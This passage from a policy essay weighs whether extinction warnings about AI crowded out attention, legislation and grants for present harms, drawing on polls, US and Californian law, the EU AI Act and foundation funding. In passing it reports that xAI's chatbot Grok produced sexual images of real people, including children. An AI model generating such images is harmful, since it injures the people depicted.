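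The sample would also have to be much bigger. Allaham and colleagues found about 2,100 articles on discrimination in 34 months, about 62 a month. Even if nothing changed, chance would make the monthly count vary by about 15 either way (1.96 × √62), so a fall of a fifth would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. News also comes in bursts, which makes a real change even harder to detect. Detecting a fall of 5 per cent in a single month would take more than a thousand such stories a month, and preferably several surges to compare.

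The timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the warnings. They came in the run-up to the midterm elections, when data centres were an issue in several important races. If newspapers ran more stories about electricity bills in September, the candidates may have been the reason. Dario Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's resignation, so a researcher couldn't separate the effect of a whistleblower from that of a chief executive. That distinction matters to critics who blame the companies.

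### What people told the pollsters

Polls are better than news archives at showing what people worry about, and by 2026 they showed Americans worried about many effects of AI. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent expected fewer jobs over the next decade and reported that this concern had risen. In February, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities thought AI would put their personal information at risk. By the autumn, most Americans also thought AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll reported in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

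These are different samples, so they can't show whether the same people hold both worries. The most useful poll, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), asked Americans both kinds of question together. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders's Associated Press report, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

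The published totals don't include the overlap, but they can be used to work out its range. If 80 per cent of adults care about human control and 80 per cent care about workers, at least 60 per cent must care about both, because only 20 per cent don't care about human control. This assumes the pollsters asked everyone both questions. The overlap can't be more than 80 per cent, and it would be 64 per cent if the two views were unrelated.

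So most Americans can regard both problems as very important at once, which is hard to reconcile with any version of the distraction charge in which fear of AI taking over leaves no room for concern about jobs. It doesn't show whether the two concerns help or hinder each other, because the share of people who hold both could be anywhere from a little below 64 per cent to well above it. "Human control" is also broader than extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job, and that he could picture driverless trucks running on the interstate all day and night. He might well want humans to keep control of trucks to protect his job, without worrying about extinction.

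If AP-NORC published the overlap and it was 75 per cent, people who worried about one problem would clearly be more likely to worry about the other, but that wouldn't show that one worry causes the other. People might report both because they distrust technology companies, read a lot of news, or tend to call everything "very important" in polls. Fear of losing a job might also make stories about rogue AI more believable.

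Worry about extinction and worry about present harms can be positively correlated even when the first displaces the second. In this invented example, Ann and Ben rate both worries from 0 to 10 before and after a surge of extinction news.

| | Extinction, before | Jobs, before | Extinction, after | Jobs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose Ann worries more than Ben about both jobs and AI extinction on two dates. A poll on either date would find that the person more worried about one is also more worried about the other. But between the two dates, Ann's concern about jobs falls by two points while her fear of extinction rises by four. A pollster would have to ask Ann twice to notice this, and even then something other than the extinction news might have reassured her about jobs. Pew could look for such changes because it draws its respondents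 from the standing American Trends Panel and can question the same people again.

Polls taken at different times are hard to compare. In February, 63 per cent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)). In AP-NORC's autumn poll, 64 per cent said it was developing too fast. These similar totals don't show that the surge had no effect, because Pew allowed people to say they weren't sure, and 16 per cent did. Among people with an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 75 per cent in Pew's poll and about 65 per cent in AP-NORC's. It is implausible that concern fell, so the difference is almost certainly due to the wording.

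The best trend comes from a question that Pew repeats. In June 2025, 50 per cent of adults said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and in June 2026 it was 52 per cent (Pew Research Center (2026)). The latest figure alone has a margin of error of nearly two points, so there may have been no change. Both surveys came before the September surge, so they are a baseline for the next survey. Axios thought that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject, and polls from earlier in the year support that. By late 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues had seen little strong evidence that the *Statement on AI Risk* and the publicity after it had raised the public's interest. If so, the public wasn't concerned enough about extinction before 2026 for it to have displaced much concern about present harms.

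### Attention can fall while worry stays

Steady polls don't rule out that extinction warnings displaced news coverage of present harms. In the Covid-19 studies by Sisco, Evensen and their colleagues, attention to climate change fell while concern about it held steady. If AI follows the same pattern, newspapers could have dropped a third of their stories on hiring software in September 2026 and eight in ten Americans would still have told AP-NORC that protecting workers was very important.

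Job loss is the present harm most likely to keep public attention when other concerns compete for it. People don't need news coverage to know they have a job to lose, much as most people in Britain didn't need reminding about the climate. The 2026 polls contain a lot about jobs and very little about biased lending or faulty benefits software, which affect fewer people, many of whom never find out.

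Grunewald looked for a longer-running comparison in environmental policy, where climate change might have distracted governments from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Over the past three decades, the share of deaths from air pollution has fallen in rich and middle-income countries but not in the poorest ones. Santosh Harish, an air pollution expert Grunewald cites, didn't think climate change had been a distraction. Rich countries mostly took up climate change after they had brought air pollution under control, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution. Grunewald admits that deaths might have fallen faster if governments had never heard of climate change. The order of events also differs in AI, where extinction warnings arrived while most governments were still deciding what to do about present harms.

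Lost coverage matters more for the harms that journalists uncover themselves. Allaham and colleagues point to the reporters who helped expose the Dutch child benefit scandal and the bias in COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending, and to the newspaper articles that make up much of the AI Incident Database. If an editor has such a reporter cover extinction warnings for a few months, the next faulty algorithm may go unnoticed. Polls wouldn't show this effect, because people can't worry about a harm they have never heard of.

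## Laws, public bodies and research money

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald also examined what governments and foundations had done since the extinction warnings of that spring. If the warnings were diverting effort, new policies should have neglected present harms, and groups working on those harms should have struggled to raise money. He found little sign of either. But he was writing within weeks of the main decisions, and governments have since reversed, delayed or rewritten several of them.

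### The American order and its repeal

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the *Statement on AI Risk*. The part that mattered most to people worried about catastrophe required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Much of the rest directed federal agencies to deal with bias, fraud, deception, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who had complained that month that talk of extinction shifts legislators' attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". The critics Grunewald found thought it would be hard to enforce, or that it dealt too much with the uses of AI and too little with the data behind it, but they didn't complain that it neglected current harms.

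The executive order covered both extreme risks and discrimination, but this shows only that officials could fit both into one document, since an order has no length limit. Carrying it out would have been a better test of whether work on one took staff from the other, because agencies have limited staff. Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His party's platform had promised the repeal, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The change of government is therefore enough to explain the loss of the discrimination provisions, whether or not extinction warnings distract from present harms.

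Congress gave plenty of attention to present harms. Between June and November 2023, its members introduced bipartisan bills on liability for AI content, privacy, workers' rights, disclosure, election interference, deepfakes and transparency. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so these bills are weak evidence on their own. But in May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. By then, Congress had passed no law aimed at extinction risk.

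### Bletchley and the British institute

Two days after Biden's order, Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to extinction, such as losing control of advanced systems. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers had said from the outset that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That is a good defence only if someone was already dealing with those problems.

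The British evidence that extinction warnings distract from present harms is mixed. The government's policy was to leave AI to existing regulators, and in 2025 Parliament loosened the legal limits on fully automated decisions about people. Both look like the kind of neglect the critics feared. But ministers first proposed loosening those limits in a bill of July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the extinction warnings can't have been the original cause.

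The summit also produced the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its initial plans covered misuse, security, loss of control and "societal impacts". In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work on criminal misuse.

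The timing does not fit well with the criticism that extinction talk created an institute which then dropped the harms Buolamwini studies. The institute's remit included societal impacts when ministers were most interested in extinction, and the institute dropped bias after that interest had cooled. Kyle put fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms, near the centre of the new remit. Washington is a likelier influence, because the new administration there regarded work on AI bias as political. Days before the renaming, Vice-President J.D. Vance had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by hand-wringing about safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. Only the government's internal papers could show how much each motive mattered.

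### What California signed and vetoed

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several laws on sexual and election deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and build in a way to shut a model down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits if they caused a disaster. Newsom said it could burden the state's companies. He also objected, as Swoboda and colleagues note, that it ignored smaller, specialised models that could prove just as disruptive, an argument from the side of those who criticise extinction warnings.

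Within weeks a federal judge blocked one of the election deepfake laws on free speech grounds, which were unrelated to extinction.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. In the same session he signed a law requiring makers of companion chatbots to have a plan for users who talk about suicide, and vetoed SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. The veto is the best Californian example for the distraction charge, since it came within about two weeks of his signing a law on catastrophic risks.

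Cost to business explains the whole pattern better. Newsom vetoed the demanding bills on catastrophic risk (SB 1047) and workplace software (SB 7), and he signed lighter laws of both kinds. He had said that SB 7 was too broad. The legislature might still have written a better workplace bill if it hadn't spent two years arguing about SB 1047 and its successor, but testing that would require comparing the committees' hearing hours before and after 2023.

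### The EU AI Act before the extinction warnings

The AI Act is the most important test of the distraction charge, because Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch blames extinction talk for helping to weaken it. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, granting credit or deciding who gets public benefits. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to count as high-risk.

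The proposal regulated uses, so it barely covered a model like GPT-4, which has many uses. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces how that changed. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, excluded general-purpose AI from the law during Slovenia's six-month presidency, then brought it back under France's, with some of the high-risk duties. In December 2022, a few days after the launch of ChatGPT, the Council agreed on a position that left the details for later. A company could have escaped the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

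Lawmakers were arguing about general-purpose AI more than a year before the extinction warnings. When the European Parliament debated its version of the AI Act on 13 June 2023, two weeks after the *Statement on AI Risk*, several speakers raised the open letters and existential risk. By one account, transparency and fairness received somewhat less attention than before, though police use of live facial recognition was also a major subject.

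The text that Parliament adopted the next day gave a different impression. It would have required developers of foundation models (large models that other companies build on) to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Warnings about extinction may have made members more willing to regulate these models, but most of what they asked for concerned more immediate harms.

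### The deal of December 2023

Negotiations on the AI Act between Parliament, Council and Commission stalled on 10 November 2023. Germany, France and Italy wanted foundation models to face only "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes this position to pressure from two European developers, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, and describes competition with China as one of the industry's favourite arguments. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the American companies lobbied more broadly, to limit the rules on both foundation models and high-risk uses.

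People who feared extinction from AI lobbied against exempting powerful models from the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Save the EU AI Act* attacked the proposed exemption. The institute had been influential in Brussels for some time. NEWS.am, retelling a Politico report, says it shaped some of the act's most controversial parts and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. The same report mentions a worry that the institute was distracting people from more pressing issues. But in November 2023 the institute and fundamental rights groups were defending the same rules.

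Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, thought Parliament's approach to the EU's AI Act had prevailed. The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

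The computing threshold is the clearest effect of extinction warnings on the act. Researchers in AI governance had suggested using computing power to identify dangerous models, and an influential paper in July 2023 gave 10^26 calculations as an example. The negotiators considered figures from 10^21 upward. They added the rules for models and kept the high-risk rules on hiring, credit and benefits. If extinction warnings displaced anything at this stage, it was negotiating time. When the final talks paused after 22 hours, the negotiators had settled the rules for models but not those for police surveillance. Tired negotiators may have conceded more on surveillance than they would have with fewer subjects to discuss, but France and other governments wanted exceptions for the police regardless.

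### Which risks became compulsory

The best evidence for displacement in Europe comes from a more obscure document, the code of practice that fills in the details of the act's rules on models. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups helped to draft it. A company that follows the code can more easily show that it obeys the law.

In March 2025 the third draft required developers of the most powerful models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination, which had been compulsory, moved to an optional list with privacy, child sexual abuse images and threats to democracy. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) protested in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that these harms were already happening. Laura Caroli had helped to write the act as a parliamentary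 staff member, and the other two belonged to the working group. The compulsory list covered both routes to extinction that Swoboda and colleagues describe, while assessing the harms that most concern Timnit Gebru or Buolamwini had become voluntary.

The drafters had a legal argument, because the act says a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Small models discriminate too, so on a strict reading discrimination doesn't count. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* had already asked whether this definition would leave out many known risks of smaller models. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues answered that a risk can also become systemic because so many people use a model. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, added that the strict reading made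 Europe an outlier. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, had treated privacy as a systemic risk, and Bengio was also one of the chairs of the code.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blamed corporate pressure. Someone at a workshop on the code had told them that it needed fewer requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, which Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes. The first draft, in November 2024, had also included the automation of AI research, a major worry for people who fear extinction, and that too was dropped from the separate list of compulsory risks. So the drafters seem to have been shortening the list in general.

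Even so, they had to choose which risks to keep, and kept loss of control and dropped discrimination. Without the warnings of 2023, loss of control would probably not have been on the list. It is harder to say whether discrimination would then have stayed on it. The biggest developers already had their own procedures for testing weapons and cyber risks, so they had little to change to meet those requirements. Developers might have resisted the discrimination requirement just as hard if it had been the only one.

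The final code came out in July 2025. It kept the four compulsory risks but required developers to consider others, including risks to fundamental rights, when identifying a model's systemic risks. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiators on the act, said his side had secured important provisions on rights and developers had "obtained important concessions". In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS called the result a significant step.

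### The delay of 2026

The code affected only the biggest models. The high-risk rules, due to start in August 2026, were supposed to be the main protection against biased hiring or lending software. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*, and the Council adopted it on 29 June.

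| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | Not in the act | December 2026 |

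This seems at first to support Kayser-Bril. The rules for powerful models started on time, while people who lose a job or a loan to faulty software must wait another sixteen months for protection. The wait may be longer, because systems on the market before the new date may be exempt from most of the duties unless their makers change them substantially.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, lists other parts of the act that became weaker. A company that decides its own system isn't high-risk must still register it but no longer has to publish its reasons. AI in machinery mostly moved to separate product rules, which weren't written to address surveillance of workers or discrimination. Companies' duty to train staff who use AI is looser. The groups did save the requirement that some organisations assess how a high-risk system would affect people's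 rights.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards, which companies were meant to follow to prove that they complied. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service has since updated, describes how the standards bodies fell behind. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, the month of the *Statement on AI Risk*. The bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August. The first finished standard appeared in October 2026. The rules on general-purpose models didn't depend on this process, because the Commission could point developers to the code.

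Officials working on the code might have had less time to help with the high-risk rules. That would be real displacement, and staff-time records from the Commission's AI Office could reveal it. But committees at the European standards bodies write the standards, so any such effect was probably small compared with the committees' own delays.

The official explanation for reopening the law was competitiveness. Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the package to reports by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi on Europe's economy, and to a declaration in Budapest in November 2024 in which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission produced ten such packages, on subjects including farming, chemicals, defence and food safety. These serve as a rough placebo test, because the Commission also loosened fertiliser rules, which nobody had been warning were a distraction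 from human extinction.

Opponents of the amendment gave other explanations for it. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, blames American threats of high tariffs and lobbying by technology companies, whose annual lobbying spending in Brussels had risen by more than a third in two years, to €151 million. The joint paper blames industry, the German government and the Commission's desire to deregulate. It also accuses the Commission of relying on discussions with companies and skipping a proper impact assessment.

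AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril's organisation, signed that paper two months after publishing his article. The paper describes in detail who weakened the act but doesn't mention extinction. The summary on AlgorithmWatch's website, *The AI Omnibus*, likewise blames "simplification". Perhaps the campaigners left the argument out because it wouldn't have changed any votes. But if they had seen evidence that extinction talk caused the delay, the paper was the natural place to present it.

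Kayser-Bril says Ursula von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the act a few months after her speech of September 2023. The public dispute in those months was over the models. France, Germany and Italy wanted weaker rules for them, while extinction campaigners wanted stronger ones. Kayser-Bril's account holds only if the warnings weakened the parts of the law that dealt with present harms, and most of those parts survived the negotiations. The serious weakening came more than two years later, after the period he was mainly writing about, and the Commission had many other reasons for it.

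A subtler version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Extinction talk may have taught politicians to see powerful models as the serious danger and biased software as a matter of paperwork, and so influenced what they chose to cut. Nothing in the public record supports or contradicts this, though the ban on sexual deepfakes counts somewhat against it. Parliament fought for that ban after xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced sexual images of real people, including children, so lawmakers did attend to a present harm when it was shocking enough. The joint paper criticises a "selective recognition of harms", in which some victims attract political and media attention and others are overlooked. By that reasoning, deepfakes may have drawn attention away from biased hiring software as much as extinction warnings did.

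Some lawyers think the debate exaggerates what changed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive.

### Grants for work on present harms

Grunewald also checked whether foundations had turned away from the critics. He compiled a list of grants from two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, to the Algorithmic Justice League, Gebru's institute DAIR and AI for the People, which all work on present harms.

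| Recipient | Foundation | Before 2023 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $0.21m (2019), $0.20m (2020), $0.57m over five years (2021) | $1.33m over three years |
| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur | None listed | $0.50m over two years |
| DAIR | Ford | $1.00m over three years (2021) | $1.10m over two years |
| DAIR | MacArthur | $1.00m over two years (2021) | None listed |
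| AI for the People | Ford | $0.30m (2021) | None listed |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | $0.20m over two years (2021) | $0.35m over two years |

Ford's 2021 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was worth about $0.11 million a year, and its 2023 grant about $0.44 million a year. The trend in DAIR's funding is less clear. Its two grants from 2021 were together worth about $0.83 million a year, and its one grant from 2023 about $0.55 million a year, but the apparent drop may only mean that MacArthur renewed its support later.

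The grants total $3.07 million in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023, a rise of 7 per cent, which was less than American inflation over those two years. Funding for the three groups was therefore roughly flat, although the extinction warnings had brought AI more news coverage and one might have expected grants for every kind of AI work to grow. Only the two Ford grants dated August 2023 are known to have come after that spring's warnings, and foundations take months to decide. Grunewald accepts that donors' priorities could have changed later. His evidence rules out little beyond a sudden collapse in funding.

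Larger sums followed on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, when ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms and for AI in the public interest. On the same day Kamala Harris, then vice-president, said in London that a pensioner who loses a health plan because of a faulty algorithm might also call that threat existential. The timing suggests that a summit focused heavily on extinction gave people working on present harms an occasion to raise money. However, the foundations set no deadline, and the pledge could include grants they would have made anyway. In October 2025 a group of ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a fund of $500 million over five years for keeping people's interests at the centre of AI.

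The clearest loss of money for research on present harms came in April 2025, when the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, singling out work on diversity and misinformation. This put research on biased software and fake news at risk. The change of government is again enough to explain the loss, since the administration was hostile to these subjects and wasn't moving the money into research on AI extinction risk.

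### The billion dollars for extinction risk

The best-known figure for spending on the other side is $1 billion, from Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of donors. David Sacks called it "propaganda money". According to Roytburg, the donors besides Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn include Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and has since been convicted of fraud.

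The sum covers very different things. Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy paid for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic. A grant for a mathematician to study how models represent their goals is hardly propaganda, and the research might help with present harms too. No breakdown of the total by year or purpose has been published, so nobody can tell how much of it paid for campaigning. If it covers ten years, it comes to about $100 million a year, the same annual rate as Humanity AI. The two sides' funding would then be closer in scale than the total suggests, although most of Humanity AI's money has not yet been spent.

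The donors' money also didn't rise and fall with the warnings. One of the biggest funders of extinction research disappeared when FTX collapsed in November 2022, a few months before extinction became a mainstream subject.

To show that this spending took money from work on present harms, a critic would have to find a donor who switched from funding that work to funding research on extinction risk. The public record shows mostly separate donors. Moskovitz and Tallinn were paying for research on extinction risk years before 2023, and Ford and MacArthur kept supporting the critics afterwards. Work on present harms could still have lost people rather than money, since a graduate student may follow the better-paid fellowship. Roytburg and Miller mapped conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and those papers could show how many authors moved from ethics to safety after the spring of 2023 and how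 many moved the other way.
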